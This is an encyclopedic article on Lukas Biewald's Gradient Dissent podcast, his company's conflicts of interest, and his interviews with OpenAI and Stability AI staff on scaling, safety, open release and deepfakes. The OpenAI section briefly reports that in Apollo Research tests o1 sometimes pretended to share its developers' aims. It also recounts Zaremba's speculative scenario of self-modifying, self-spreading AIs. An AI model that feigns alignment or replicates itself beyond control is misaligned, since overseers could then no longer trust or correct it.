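# Lukas Biewald's Gradient Dissent interviews with foundation-model companies

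## The host, the podcast and his stake in the subject

*Gradient Dissent* is an interview podcast about machine learning. Lukas Biewald, an American entrepreneur, has hosted it since 2020, and Weights & Biases, the company he co-founded, produces it. Weights & Biases sells software to people who train AI models, so Biewald is a supplier to many of the people he interviews. Between 2021 and 2023 he spoke with senior people at three companies that build large general-purpose models: OpenAI, which released ChatGPT in November 2022; Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion; and Cohere, a Canadian firm that sells language models to businesses. Some of the interviews took place before ChatGPT's release and others after it. At the time, it was still unclear how much more capable larger models would become, who should have access to them, and who would make money from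 them.

### Some terms

A foundation model is a large model that its maker trains once on broad data and then adapts to many tasks. It consists of a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters, and a fixed procedure that combines them with an input to produce an output. During training, the model makes a prediction, and a program measures the error and adjusts each parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. Engineers call this gradient descent, and the podcast's title is a play on the term.

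A language model's size is usually measured by its number of parameters. GPT-3, which OpenAI introduced in 2020, has 175 billion. At two bytes each, they fill 350 gigabytes, several times the memory of a single graphics chip (GPU) of that period, so even running the model required several chips. Kimi K3, a Chinese model from July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, sixteen times as many, according to Lena Park of the news site Forkast. But only 104 billion of them are active at once, whereas GPT-3 used all of its parameters for every word, so the parameter count is a poorer guide to running costs than it was in 2020.

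Compute means the amount of calculation needed to train or run a model, and also the chips that do it. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six arithmetic operations per parameter for each word or word fragment in the training text. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and was trained on about 300 billion words and fragments, so its training took roughly 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion, or 3 × 10²³, operations. Nearly all of this went into pre-training, the first and largest stage, in which a language model learns to predict the next word of a huge body of text. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen dataset, such as a hospital's own records, and usually takes a tiny fraction of the compute.

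A scaling law is an empirical formula for how a model's error falls as parameters, data and compute grow. In its simplest form, the error *L* is proportional to *N*^−α, where *N* is the number of parameters and α is a constant found by experiment. OpenAI researchers put α at about 0.076 in 2020, which means that doubling the parameters lowers the error by about 5 per cent, as long as data and compute do not run short. The gain is modest, but the pattern held over several orders of magnitude, so a company could estimate a larger model's error before paying to train it. The formula forecasts how well a model will predict text but not which skills it will have, and much of the argument about scaling concerns that gap.

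A company that has trained a model can publish the parameters for anyone to download, run and modify. The model is then open, whether or not the company also publishes its training data and code. Alternatively, the company can keep the parameters on its own servers and sell access through an API, which lets customers send requests to the model and receive its answers.

### Biewald and Weights & Biases

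Biewald founded his first company, CrowdFlower, with Chris Van Pelt in 2007. The company, later renamed Figure Eight, split jobs such as labelling photographs or judging search results into small tasks and paid people online to do them. Customers used the labels to train their models. The Australian data company Appen bought the business in 2019. By then Biewald and Van Pelt had started Weights & Biases with Shawn Lewis. McKay's *CoreWeave Acquires Weights & Biases in a $1.7 Billion AI Cloud Play* dates that company to 2017.

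Weights & Biases' original product keeps records of model training. Training involves many choices, such as the model's size, which data to include and how far to move the parameters at each step. A team may try hundreds of combinations, and without a record it soon loses track of which settings produced which result. An engineer adds a few lines to the training program, and the software then logs the settings, the error at each step and the load on the chips, and plots them as curves that colleagues can compare. If the error suddenly jumps in the second week of an expensive run, the log helps the team find out when the trouble began and what had changed. AIwire's *CoreWeave Aims to Expand AI Capabilities with Weights & Biases Acquisition* (2025) lists experiment tracking, model optimisation and workflow automation as the company's main lines.

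Weights & Biases has since widened its product range. CoreWeave's *2025 Annual Report* describes separate products for pre-training, further training afterward, serving finished models to users, and testing and monitoring agents (AI systems that carry out tasks in several steps).

### The podcast

Biewald's Weights & Biases podcast, *Gradient Dissent* (2020), had reached 138 episodes by early June 2026, about 120 hours of audio, with a median length of 53 minutes. A few are not his own interviews. In November 2023, for example, the feed carried the first episode of a business offshoot, in which two other hosts interviewed Van Pelt. The podcast has slowed since its busiest year, 2021, which had 36 episodes. Its dated episode list has 24 for 2024 and 15 for 2025.

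Three more episodes came out after May 2026. On 16 June Biewald spoke with Dan Klein, a Berkeley computer scientist whose company is trying to build models that check their own work. Lin Qiao of Fireworks, which runs models for other businesses, appeared on 3 August, and Drew Baglino, a former Tesla executive who now makes power equipment for data centres, appeared on 18 August. In early November a Danish podcast directory still listed the Baglino interview as the newest, which makes nine episodes for the year to that point.

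According to its blurb, the show covers "the intricacies of bringing models into production", and its intended audience is people who do this for a living. Biewald mostly asks what a working engineer would ask. The audience is probably not large by the standards of popular podcasts, but the only public evidence is weak. Biewald's page on Apple Podcasts showed 69 ratings, averaging 4.8 out of 5.

He has had a habit of closing interviews by asking which topic in machine learning is underrated and which step is hardest in getting from an idea for a model to a model in use. The chapter titles of some episodes show both questions. In December 2023 Joe Spisak of Meta finished with why AI for science is underrated and then the biggest problems in real-world applications, and an interview with Jerry Liu of the software company LlamaIndex, published in January 2024, ended on the same two subjects.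 Chapter titles from 2025 and 2026 show no such ending, so he may have dropped it. The second question is useful to ask an executive because it invites an account of what goes wrong. It is also close to market research, because Weights & Biases sells tools for getting models from idea to use.

The guests have changed with the industry. Early names in the index of Weights & Biases' *Gradient Dissent* include Rachael Tatman on linguistics and conversational AI, Brandon Rohrer on robots and Jack Clark, later a co-founder of Anthropic, on trustworthy AI systems. Other entries from Weights & Biases include Polly Fordyce on microfluidics, the handling of tiny volumes of liquid. These were researchers and working engineers, often with a narrow technical subject. From 2022 more guests came from companies that make models, among them Stability AI, Cohere and, in 2023, Meta and Nomic AI, which both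 release open models. By 2025 the typical guest ran a business that builds on models or supplies their makers, such as the coding tool Cursor, the translation service DeepL, the data-labelling firm Surge AI or the database company ClickHouse. The periods overlap a good deal. OpenAI's Wojciech Zaremba appeared in 2021, and sellers of chips and cloud computing were already frequent guests in 2024. Biewald used to work in data labelling himself, and Surge AI's founder, Edwin Chen, explained to him why he thinks the traditional approach is broken.

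### Customers, then an owner

Several companies on the guest list were paying Biewald's company. Christy (2025), in *Nvidia-backed cloud firm CoreWeave to acquire AI developer platform Weights & Biases*, names OpenAI and Meta as users of the company's product, and McKay adds Nvidia. OpenAI and Biewald's company also had an integration between their products. A host in this position has good access and knows which technical questions to ask, but he also has reason not to embarrass a customer.

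Biewald's commercial interest also bears on the substance of the interviews. Weights & Biases earns money when organisations train or fine-tune models. If three or four companies trained everything and everyone else rented the result through an API, it would have a few very large customers and not many others. It would do better in a world of many smaller models, of the kind Emad Mostaque of Stability AI argued for on the show. So when Biewald asks whether ordinary companies will go on training their own models, he is also asking about the future of his business. The question is still a reasonable one, and many of his listeners' jobs depended on the answer too.

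On 4 March 2025, CoreWeave, a company that rents out GPUs and the data centres around them, announced that it would buy Weights & Biases. On 5 May it reported that the purchase was complete (CoreWeave, 2025). The price was about $1.7 billion. The technology site The Information first reported that figure, citing unnamed sources, when the companies had disclosed no terms. CoreWeave's web page for the March announcement now gives the same number. Biewald had been chief executive of Weights & Biases. The May release quotes him as co-founder of Weights & Biases and gives him no title at CoreWeave. He has continued to host the show under the Weights & Biases name.

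CoreWeave, the new owner, has a much larger stake in the subject than Weights & Biases had alone, because its business depends on the makers of large models continuing to buy enormous amounts of compute. It counts nine of the ten leading model providers among its customers. Its revenue rose from $1.9 billion in 2024 to $5.1 billion in 2025, when it lost $1.2 billion. At the start of 2025 a single customer accounted for 85 per cent of its backlog of contracted revenue, but by the end of the year none accounted for more than 35 per cent.

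Weights & Biases helps to bring in that business. CoreWeave's chief executive, Michael Intrator, said that Weights & Biases customers signed cloud contracts worth hundreds of millions of dollars in the second half of 2025, according to Constellation Research's *CoreWeave tops $5 billion in revenue for 2025*. Biewald makes the podcast for the engineers who use the software, and they often advise their employers on where to rent GPUs. CoreWeave has promised that the software will keep working with other companies' clouds, and Biewald repeated the promise when the sale closed.

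Biewald published the OpenAI, Stability AI and Cohere interviews between 2021 and 2023, the last of them almost two years before CoreWeave agreed to buy his company. Any leanings in these interviews therefore come from his own business and views.

### The interview with Corey Sanders

Biewald's clearest conflict of interest was his 53-minute interview with Corey Sanders, published on 6 January 2026. Sanders is a senior vice president at CoreWeave, the parent company of Weights & Biases. Weights & Biases' show notes for the episode, *Inside the $41B AI Cloud Challenging Big Tech*, link to both companies but do not mention this relationship. Biewald may have disclosed it on air, but someone who read only the notes would take Sanders for an ordinary guest.

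Sanders argued that general-purpose clouds start to break down under very large AI workloads, and that the industry is therefore moving to specialised providers, or "neo clouds". The argument starts from the cost of idle chips. A large training run spreads one model over thousands of GPUs, which have to exchange results continually. If data arrives late or one machine fails, many of the others wait. The customer cares about goodput, the share of paid time that goes into useful progress rather than waiting, crashes and repeated work. The big general-purpose clouds developed around websites and databases, where jobs are mostly small and independent, and a single slow machine does little harm.

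CoreWeave makes the same case to its shareholders and describes what it does differently. Its customers' programs run directly on the machines, without the software layer that ordinarily lets several customers share one computer. It keeps copies of training data on the GPU machines so the chips spend less time waiting for data. Its monitoring software checks for signs of failure so staff can replace a machine before it stalls a job.

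The engineering problem is real, but customers may not need a specialised company to solve it. Google, which runs one of the large general-purpose clouds, trains its own leading models in its own data centres, on chips it designed. Microsoft, which runs another, is a CoreWeave customer, according to Christy. CoreWeave may do the job better, or Microsoft may only have been short of GPUs. CoreWeave cites good results in a benchmarking programme run by Nvidia, its main chip supplier and one of its backers. Its top rating from SemiAnalysis, an outside research firm, is better evidence.

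Sanders has also made his case to an outside host, Chris Benson of the podcast *Practical AI*. Biewald, for his part, has interviewed competitors of CoreWeave, his company's owner. In November 2025, six months after the sale, he spoke to Tuhin Srivastava of Baseten, which, like Fireworks, serves models to users much as one of the newer Weights & Biases products does. In March 2026 he interviewed Aaron Katz of ClickHouse, which had just bought Langfuse, a rival to the Weights & Biases tool for monitoring agents. Akshay Agrawal had come on in January 2025 to talk about Marimo, his company's open-source programming notebook, and CoreWeave bought Marimo too that October.

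## OpenAI: Wojciech Zaremba and Peter Welinder on risk, scale and selling GPT-3

OpenAI began in late 2015 as a non-profit laboratory with the stated aim of building artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that matches people across nearly all intellectual work, and using it for everyone's benefit. By 2021 it also had a commercial arm, which sold access to GPT-3. On 3 June that year Biewald released *Wojciech Zaremba — What Could Make AI Conscious?* (2021), an interview with one of the laboratory's co-founders. Zaremba had led the robotics team, which trained a mechanical hand to solve a Rubik's cube. Biewald's company had long worked with that team, and he told listeners he was rooting for it.

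### Safety and capability

Biewald asked why an organisation with a safety mission seemed mostly to show off how powerful AI could be. Zaremba answered that two of OpenAI's most productive lines of work started as safety research. One group wanted to predict what resources AGI would require, so it studied how models change with scale and found that OpenAI could make its own models much better by enlarging them. Another group wanted to teach models what people consider good and bad, and began with a simple case, the quality of a summary. People compared pairs of summaries, a second model learned to predict their preferences, and OpenAI trained the language model to write summaries that the second model would score highly. This technique, training on human feedback, also made models more useful.

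Zaremba suggested that safety and capability "may be the same thing", at least where safety means being able to control the model. Customers and safety researchers both want a model that still gives sensible answers when a question differs slightly from its training data.

Good evidence for this came early in 2022, when OpenAI made InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained on human feedback, the default for its customers. OpenAI's researchers reported that people preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times as large. Peter Welinder, who ran the product, told Biewald that the original sometimes continued an innocent sentence with something very dark. The new version did this less often and was also a better product.

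But control is only part of safety, because a model that follows instructions well will also follow a swindler's. Competitors could also learn from research on scaling how to build stronger models, whatever the motive for that research. And some new abilities make a model harder to trust. *OpenAI o1*, an online summary of documents about a model the company released in 2024, cites tests by Apollo Research, a firm that looks for deceptive behaviour in AI, in which the model sometimes pretended to share its developers' aims. Apollo had prompted the model to misbehave, so the result shows what it could do but is little evidence of how often it would.

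In 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, GPT-3's predecessor, but at first withheld the largest version for fear of misuse. Miles Brundage of its policy team told Biewald in 2020, in Weights & Biases' *Miles Brundage — Societal Impacts of Artificial Intelligence*, that avoiding harm had conflicted with letting other researchers check the work. OpenAI eventually released the full model, partly because it wrote hardly more convincing text than the next-largest version. With GPT-3 the company released no parameters and sold access through an API, the kind of policy that Emad Mostaque of Stability AI would criticise on the show.

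Later in the interview, Biewald returned to OpenAI's showmanship, saying some people felt that it chose projects almost as media events, such as its program for the video game Dota 2. Zaremba denied that anyone picked a project for publicity. He said OpenAI had people who were very good at presenting its work, and that nobody would have complained if it had released GPT-3 as a text file. He said Dota, which he thought Elon Musk had suggested, was hard enough that progress would be undeniable. By contrast, he said, researchers had spent years making simulated figures walk, and none of that worked on real robots.

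### Three stages of risk

Biewald raised the larger dangers through the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no sign of other civilisations in so large a universe. One possible answer is that they build AGI and it destroys them, and he asked whether Zaremba feared that.

Zaremba thought it possible, but he expected AI to develop in three stages. First it becomes very valuable commercially, perhaps a multi-trillion-dollar industry, and the main harm is lost jobs. Then it becomes a national security threat, because someone can use crowds of bots to manipulate elderly people or sway an election. He thought the way websites select what people see was already a mild form of this. In the third stage it threatens humanity's existence. He advised worrying mainly about the early stages while keeping the last in mind.

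Dealing with the stages in order is sensible if years separate them, because each then gives warning of the next. If they arrive close together, this approach leaves little time for the worst one. Zaremba recognised that much depended on how far apart the stages were.

Biewald asked twice for a probability of existential catastrophe and did not get one. Zaremba said he found it hard to think about the risk that way, and that his estimates changed with external factors. When Biewald asked which factors, since no new information was coming in, Zaremba cited the political climate.

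In April 2020, Biewald interviewed Jack Clark, then OpenAI's strategy and communications director, for Weights & Biases' *Jack Clark — Building Trustworthy AI Systems*. Clark first put the chance of an AI apocalypse at about 50 per cent. Biewald noticed that Clark was estimating how badly governments would cope once a disaster had begun, so he asked again about the chance of one starting. Clark then called a total apocalypse "a little fantastical", partly because robots were so poor that AI could do little in the physical world.

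Zaremba offered a gloomy story and a hopeful one instead of a probability. In the gloomy story, superhuman AI is almost inevitable, and several organisations compete to build it because it is so valuable. (Brundage had warned Biewald of a "race to the bottom", in which developers cut corners on safety to reach the market first.) People then modify the AIs' code, and the AIs modify their own. Zaremba compared this to mutation in DNA, which now and then produces a cancer cell that works against its host. Among many altered AIs, those that copy themselves most will become the most common, so selection would favour AIs that try to spread even if nobody designed them to.

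Biewald objected to the comparison with evolution. Plants and animals change through reproduction, a few individuals at a time, but AIs could communicate or all change at once. They might settle into a stable arrangement in which none is allowed to take another's resources.

Zaremba replied that there might well be thousands of benign AIs, but one could still stop being benign after someone changed its code. That AI would keep its skills but pursue a different goal. The others might defend the system, or their makers might never have trained them to. He thought nobody could predict what many competing AIs would do.

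Zaremba conceded more in his reply than he acknowledged. His argument no longer depends on natural selection, only on one dangerous AI and weak defences, which makes it closer to an argument about computer security. The original version also assumes that AIs can copy themselves freely. As long as copies need expensive chips, the chip owners decide which models get copied, and they will mostly choose the ones that sell.

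In the hopeful story, AI cures diseases and then leaves for the stars, as uninterested in us as we are in crystals, which also replicate. Biewald pointed out that AI expands through space in both versions, so any alien civilisation that had built AI should have left traces. Zaremba replied that perhaps we are alone in the universe.

Biewald said that inequality already felt real to him and that the political danger was starting to. He found the existential story compelling, but it did not give him the same "visceral fear" for himself and his child, and he wondered whether that was irrational. Asked whether these worries drove his work, Zaremba said that most scientists are driven by the pleasure of solving hard puzzles. He added that it would be very sad if that excitement destroyed a lot of value. Two years later, Aidan Gomez of Cohere told Biewald that people overstate the risks of AGI.

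The question in the episode's title led Zaremba to a different sort of risk, that some kinds of training might conceivably cause AI systems immense suffering. He said OpenAI had an internal chat channel about AI welfare for this reason. GPT-3 would readily describe its conscious experience, but it had been trained on a great deal of human writing about consciousness. He proposed removing all such text from the training data and then raising the topic with the model. If the model recognised the experience anyway, that would be some evidence of consciousness.

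### Closing the robotics team

When Biewald asked Zaremba why he had chosen robotics, Zaremba revealed that he had recently disbanded the robotics team. The team had planned to have robots generate their own data and learn by reinforcement learning, in which a system tries things and is rewarded when it succeeds. He still believed in the approach and would have continued at a company devoted to robots, but he had come to think that the lack of data was too great a handicap for a company trying to build AGI.

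Pre-training, he said, gives a model "100X cheaper IQ points", and other techniques can follow it. Nobody had measured the IQ of either kind of system, so the figure is a manner of speaking, but the reasoning behind it is easier to defend. A robot learning from scratch may complete a long series of movements before getting any feedback, and then learn only that it failed. A language model gets a correction at every word, and the internet supplies hundreds of billions of words at little cost. By the time it is given a particular task, it has already learned much of what the task requires.

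Zaremba thought robots might eventually get a similar start from models trained on video. But even small, short video clips need orders of magnitude more compute than words, which carry a lot of information in a few bits. The model would probably be huge, and it would have to run fast enough to control a moving arm. OpenAI preferred fields with one or two unsolved problems, and robotics had several. If Zaremba were starting a robotics company, he would hire many people to operate the machines, record a million movements and train a model to imitate them.

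His confidence in scale came partly from Dota. Some researchers had said existing reinforcement learning methods had no chance at the game, and OpenAI considered several alternatives. The existing methods worked once the team ran them at a large enough scale.

### Selling GPT-3

Zaremba also had a safety argument for selling GPT-3. If OpenAI wanted to deploy AGI one day, it should first practise with something less dangerous and see how it failed. GPT-3 could, for example, insult a user or leak secret information. He compared the remedy to aircraft safety, which relies on several layers of protection. For a language model, these might be filtered training data, human feedback and a final check on the output. He thought small bad outcomes might even be useful, because they would persuade the public that the problems were real.

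People learn most from this kind of practice when the early failures resemble the later ones. GPT-3 could produce rude text, but it could not rewrite its own code or spread between computers, the dangers in the gloomy story. Selling a model also brings in customers and revenue that a company will be reluctant to give up if the practice goes badly. Biewald turned to neuroscience without pressing him on either point.

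Eight months later, Biewald got a detailed account of how sales of GPT-3 were going in *Peter & Boris — Fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-3* (2022), published on 10 February. His guests were Welinder, OpenAI's vice president of product and partnerships, and Boris Dayma, an engineer at Weights & Biases. Welinder was an old friend of Biewald's and had been one of his company's first customers.

Welinder told Biewald that GPT-2 felt "incredibly stupid most of the time" and gave a good answer perhaps one time in twenty. GPT-3, with over a hundred times as many parameters, did the right thing 30 to 50 per cent of the time on some tasks. That was enough to start a business, because a customer could get a new task working without training a model. To translate from German, for example, the customer typed a few German sentences with their English versions, then the new German sentence, and GPT-3 continued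 the pattern.

The early successes were in jobs where a person could choose among several attempts. Companies such as Copysmith used GPT-3 to write about five drafts of a product description, and the writer picked the best. If each draft independently has a 30 per cent chance of being usable, the chance that at least one of five is usable is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83 per cent. Question answering was also popular, which surprised OpenAI. One Japanese customer preferred GPT-3 to Google Translate for technical documents, even though OpenAI had tried to filter most languages other than English out of the training data.

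A product that acts without a person making the choice needs to be right far more often. Welinder estimated that it usually needs to be right more than 90 per cent of the time, and sometimes 99 per cent. OpenAI's answer was fine-tuning, which trains the model's parameters on as many examples as the customer likes, whereas a prompt has room for only a few. About a hundred examples could improve accuracy significantly. Keeper Tax, which searches people's transactions for tax deductions, got much better results with fine-tuning.

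Welinder advised customers to start with a small set of examples, double it and watch the error rate. As an illustration, it might fall from 10 per cent to 8 after one doubling and to 6 after another. If each doubling continued to cut the rate by two percentage points, a customer who had 10 per cent errors with 100 examples would need 400 to reach 6 per cent and 1,600 to reach 2.

Customers differed in how much of this they wanted to control. Most were developers with no background in machine learning, and Welinder said developers wanted "one button" that would produce the best model. Researchers wanted to adjust the settings, such as how far each step moves the parameters and how many times training goes through the data. Welinder would have preferred a fully automatic process, and said that those two settings got a customer 90 per cent of the way.

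For Biewald this was a commercial question. OpenAI and Weights & Biases had just connected their products, so a customer could type one command and see every fine-tuning run in Weights & Biases' charts. Those charts are less useful if there is nothing to adjust, and Biewald remarked that, from Welinder's description, there might be no settings at all. Dayma said he liked to compare models of different sizes and see what more examples would add. Welinder called himself "a big Weights & Biases spokesperson", and this part of the episode is close to a joint product launch. Biewald's more searching questions were about engineering, such as whether the same data would produce the same model twice. Welinder said it nearly would, but OpenAI could not guarantee it.

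### The inner monologue

Zaremba made his most successful forecast at the end of his interview, when Biewald asked his usual question about an underrated topic. Zaremba chose models that set how much compute they use, and said one way to build them was to give the model an inner monologue while it solves a problem. Biewald went on to his next question without following up on the idea.

The idea addresses a limit on how much calculation a language model can put into an answer. A model like GPT-3 does about two arithmetic operations per parameter for each word or fragment it produces. For GPT-3, that is roughly 350 billion operations per fragment, whether the question is easy or hard. If it must answer at once in ten fragments, it can do only ten rounds of this calculation. If it first writes a thousand fragments of working, it does about a hundred times as many, and can use earlier steps in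 later ones.

OpenAI released its first model built around this idea, o1, in September 2024. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* describes using reinforcement learning to teach the model to reason productively before it answers. The model's results improved with more of that training and when it reasoned for longer about each question.

Biewald took up the subject on 4 February 2025 in *R1, OpenAI's o3, and the ARC-AGI Benchmark* (2025). His guest was Mike Knoop, co-founder of the software company Zapier and of Ndea, an AI research laboratory. The episode's notes link to ARC Prize's *An Analysis of DeepSeek's R1-Zero and R1* (2025), which compares reasoning models on ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles in which the solver has to work out an unfamiliar rule from a few examples. François Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize, gives the earlier scores in a passage quoted by Willison (2024). GPT-3 scored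 zero in 2020, and GPT-4o, a much stronger model, scored 5 per cent in 2024. The reasoning models did far better, at a price:

| Model | Score | Words and fragments per puzzle | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 15.8% | 6,000 | $0.06 |
| OpenAI o1, low effort | 20.5% | 7,000 | $0.43 |
| OpenAI o1, high effort | 35% | 22,000 | $1.31 |
| OpenAI o3 preview, low | 75.7% | 335,000 | $20 |
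| OpenAI o3 preview, high | 87.5% | 57 million | $3,400 |

The last step cost 170 times as much and raised the score by twelve points. ARC Prize believed that o3 also searched among many lines of reasoning in parallel, but this was a guess, because OpenAI had not published the method. OpenAI had also trained o3 on the benchmark's public practice puzzles.

DeepSeek, a Chinese company, did publish its method, and its results support Zaremba's view that pre-training comes first and other techniques follow. Its R1-Zero model learned to reason by reinforcement learning alone, without human-written examples of reasoning. It scored 71 per cent on a mathematics competition, against about 40 for the pre-trained model it started from. ARC Prize was more critical of pre-training and concluded that scaling it up would not lead to AGI by itself. ARC Prize also wrote that customers were holding back from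 AI agents because the agents were unreliable, and Biewald's notes list the same concern among Knoop's main points. Reasoning models let customers pay for more reliability, which GPT-3's customers could get only by fine-tuning or by choosing among drafts.

The other half of the forecast, that the model would set its own budget, took longer to come true. The o1 model decided when to stop thinking, but within a level of effort that the customer chose. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card*, from August 2025, describes a separate program that sends each question to either a fast model or a slower reasoning one. That November OpenAI released GPT-5.1 Instant, which the company said can "decide when to think before responding" (quoted in Willison, 2025). Zaremba had described such a model four and a half years earlier. He had the advantage of helping to run the company that would build it, and he mentioned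 an existing design, the universal Transformer, that could already vary how much it calculated. But in 2021 the industry was focused on making models larger.

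## Stability AI: Emad Mostaque on open models and smaller models

In autumn 2022, Biewald interviewed Emad Mostaque, a former hedge fund manager who had co-founded Stability AI in London to support models that anyone could use. Mostaque thought language models had already grown larger than they needed to be. The interview took place about ten weeks after the public release of Stable Diffusion, a model that turns a written description into a picture. Biewald released the 70-minute interview as *Emad Mostaque* (2022) on 15 November.

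Stable Diffusion's licence forbids some harmful uses, so the model was not strictly open source, although Willison (2022) called it "completely open source" in *Stable Diffusion Public Release*. But people could download the whole model and run it at home, which they could not do with OpenAI's image generator, DALL-E.

### Who made Stable Diffusion

Björn Ommer's research group at LMU Munich developed the algorithm behind Stable Diffusion, according to the university's *Revolutionizing image generation by AI* (2022). Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement* names two leaders of the project, Robin Rombach of Ommer's group and Patrick Esser of Runway, a New York company that makes AI video tools. Stability contributed the compute, about a month on its cluster of 4,000 A100s, then Nvidia's standard chip for AI. In Weights & Biases' transcript of the interview, *Emad Mostaque*, Mostaque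 also credits the researchers and calls his company a catalyst.

Stable Diffusion is a diffusion model. During training, a program adds random noise to pictures and the model learns to estimate that noise. To make a new picture, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time, guided by the user's description. The Munich group reduced the computation needed by having the model work on a compressed version of the picture. A colour image of 512 by 512 pixels has 786,432 numbers, while the compressed version has 16,384, one forty-eighth as many. The model has 890 million parameters, which fit in a file of about two gigabytes, and it ran on a good home graphics card.

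Mostaque also lent chips to outside communities, among them EleutherAI for language models, LAION for image datasets and Harmonai for music. An active member could get anything from one A100 chip to 500, and did not have to publish the result. Applications to use public supercomputers, he said, took six to twelve months to process. He had also paid for the first A100s used by Midjourney, a rival image generator. Stability set aside 10 per cent of what it earned from running an open model, half for the model's developers and half for research that Stability's affiliated developers would choose by vote.

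### The case for open release

Biewald asked whether other companies' ethical reasons for keeping their models closed had any merit. Mostaque called theirs a valid point of view, but thought they were using the wrong test. A company could estimate the benefits and harms of a release and compare them, but one afraid of scandal instead picks the option whose worst outcome it would regret least. That test favours keeping models closed, because a disaster could destroy the company, while withholding a model mostly deprives other people of its benefits.

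He then argued that bad actors already had the technology. He said Russia had tens of thousands of A100s, and free software for swapping faces in videos had existed for years. Others had published models like GPT-2, which OpenAI at first withheld, and no catastrophe had followed. He said users of 4chan, an anonymous and often abusive web forum, had used Stable Diffusion for ten weeks, mostly to make grotesque pictures that frightened themselves.

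The point about Russia is sound for governments, which can train their own models. It is much weaker for someone who wants fake nude pictures of a colleague. That person could never train an image model but can easily download one. Ten weeks was too short to find out how many people would download one for this purpose.

Mostaque also argued that the public can inspect an open model. Because the training data was public, people were already debating whether artists whose work was in it should be paid. A closed company, he said, could give its voice assistant an alluring voice that whispered to people to buy things, and no regulator would notice in time. He also objected to a few people in San Francisco deciding when Indians would be ready for the technology.

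Mostaque said the real danger was the very large models that unregulated companies were building in private. He expected GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released, to be more dangerous than GPT-4chan, a small model that a researcher had trained on 4chan posts. He wanted more oversight of large models in case the people worried about AI escaping human control were right.

Biewald asked why the rules should depend on size when Mostaque also believed small models were very powerful. Mostaque answered that the large models were not open, and that everyone can check an open model. This changed his criterion from size to openness. Large models were generally closed in 2022, but Kimi K3 is both very large and open, so the two criteria lead to opposite conclusions about it. Checking a model is also harder than checking an ordinary program. An engineer can read a program's code and see what it will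 do, but a model's parameters are billions of numbers, and researchers learn most of what they know about a model by testing it.

### Abuse images and deepfakes

Researchers did inspect the training data. Stable Diffusion was trained on part of LAION-5B, an index of 5.8 billion links to captioned pictures on the web. Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* describes how researchers compared digital fingerprints of the pictures with databases of known abuse images, so they never had to view the pictures. In December 2023 they reported more than 3,200 suspected abuse images, according to Fortune (2023).

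LAION withdrew the index at once. In August 2024 it published a cleaned version without 2,236 suspect links, many of them probably dead. LAION (2024) argues that the affair supports openness, because outsiders could examine the data and help repair it. The argument has merit, since outsiders cannot run the same check on closed models, or on the many open models whose makers keep their training data secret.

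But nobody could repair the copies already in circulation. An older, lightly filtered version of Stable Diffusion, the most popular model for generating explicit images, stayed on the model-sharing site Hugging Face for eight more months, until Runway removed it. In ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*, David Thiel, who wrote the Stanford report, calls for all such "tainted models" to be withdrawn. Anyone who had already downloaded one could keep it. Even cleaning the data may not have been enough, since researchers had long thought that a model could produce abuse images by combining adult pornography with innocent pictures of children.

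The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, identified 8,029 realistic AI-generated images and videos of child abuse in 2025, 14 per cent more than the year before, according to its *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high as public backs clampdown* (2026). Such counts depend partly on where analysts look. In *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)*, the charity suggests that the spread of open video models may have contributed to a rise in videos.

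When Biewald asked whether any use of his models made him uncomfortable, Mostaque cited someone who had fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on a living artist's pictures and released the result under the artist's name. Elsewhere in the interview he praised the same technique, saying that 10 to 100 photographs would be enough to make a "Lukas model" that could put Biewald in any scene. He was also proud that volunteers had cut the memory the technique needed from 48 gigabytes to eight in three weeks.

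*Deepfakes on Demand* (2025) reports almost 35,000 downloadable models for making pictures of particular real people, 96 per cent of them women. Many of the models' makers signalled that the models were for sexual images. The makers had started from Stable Diffusion or from Flux, a later open model, and often used a method called low-rank adaptation, which leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small addition to them. For a table of 1,000 by 1,000 parameters, the addition might be the product of two smaller tables, one 1,000 by 8 and the other 8 by 1,000, so training adjusts 16,000 numbers rather than a million. A person can make such a model from 20 pictures in 15 minutes on a powerful home computer.

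Mostaque expected social networks, the law and community norms to restrain this sort of behaviour, but the evidence since 2022 goes mostly against him. These models were available on sites that already banned them. Stable Diffusion came with a filter that replaced sexual images with a photograph of the singer Rick Astley, but users could turn it off. Stability's own API had stricter filtering that customers could not turn off.

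### Would models get smaller?

Biewald supposed that models in the cloud would keep growing while smaller versions ran on people's own devices. Mostaque disagreed. He expected cloud models to become relatively small too, and models on phones to shrink to a few hundred megabytes. He predicted a million models for different purposes rather than one that did everything.

Mostaque relied on an experiment that Google's DeepMind published in 2022, though he misremembered the sizes of the models as 67 and 180 billion parameters. DeepMind's Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, beat its older Gopher, with 280 billion, on a wide range of tests, using a similar amount of computation for training. DeepMind had trained Gopher on 300 billion tokens (words or fragments of words) and Chinchilla on 1.4 trillion. At six operations per parameter for each token, training took about 5.0 × 10²³ operations for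 Gopher and 5.9 × 10²³ for Chinchilla.

The result showed that companies had been making models too large for the amount of text they used. It did not imply that the best models would shrink, because DeepMind concluded that parameters and data should grow in equal proportion. Compute is proportional to parameters multiplied by data, so a company with a hundred times more compute should use about ten times more of each. Mostaque also told Biewald that the paper was really about better data, but DeepMind had given Chinchilla more text rather than better text.

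Mostaque also questioned whether text models needed to be so much larger than image models, given that Stable Diffusion had 890 million parameters and GPT-3 had 175 billion. Biewald thought the difference was plausible. A picture of a street can be wrong in many small details and still please the person who asked for it, whereas a language model has to store many facts.

Biewald later raised a stronger objection to the forecast. Over twenty years he had watched people get better specialised systems by building more general ones and then fine-tuning them, and he asked whether Mostaque expected that to change. Mostaque called the trend an arc, saying that adding layers to models had begun to bring smaller gains and that better data would now matter more.

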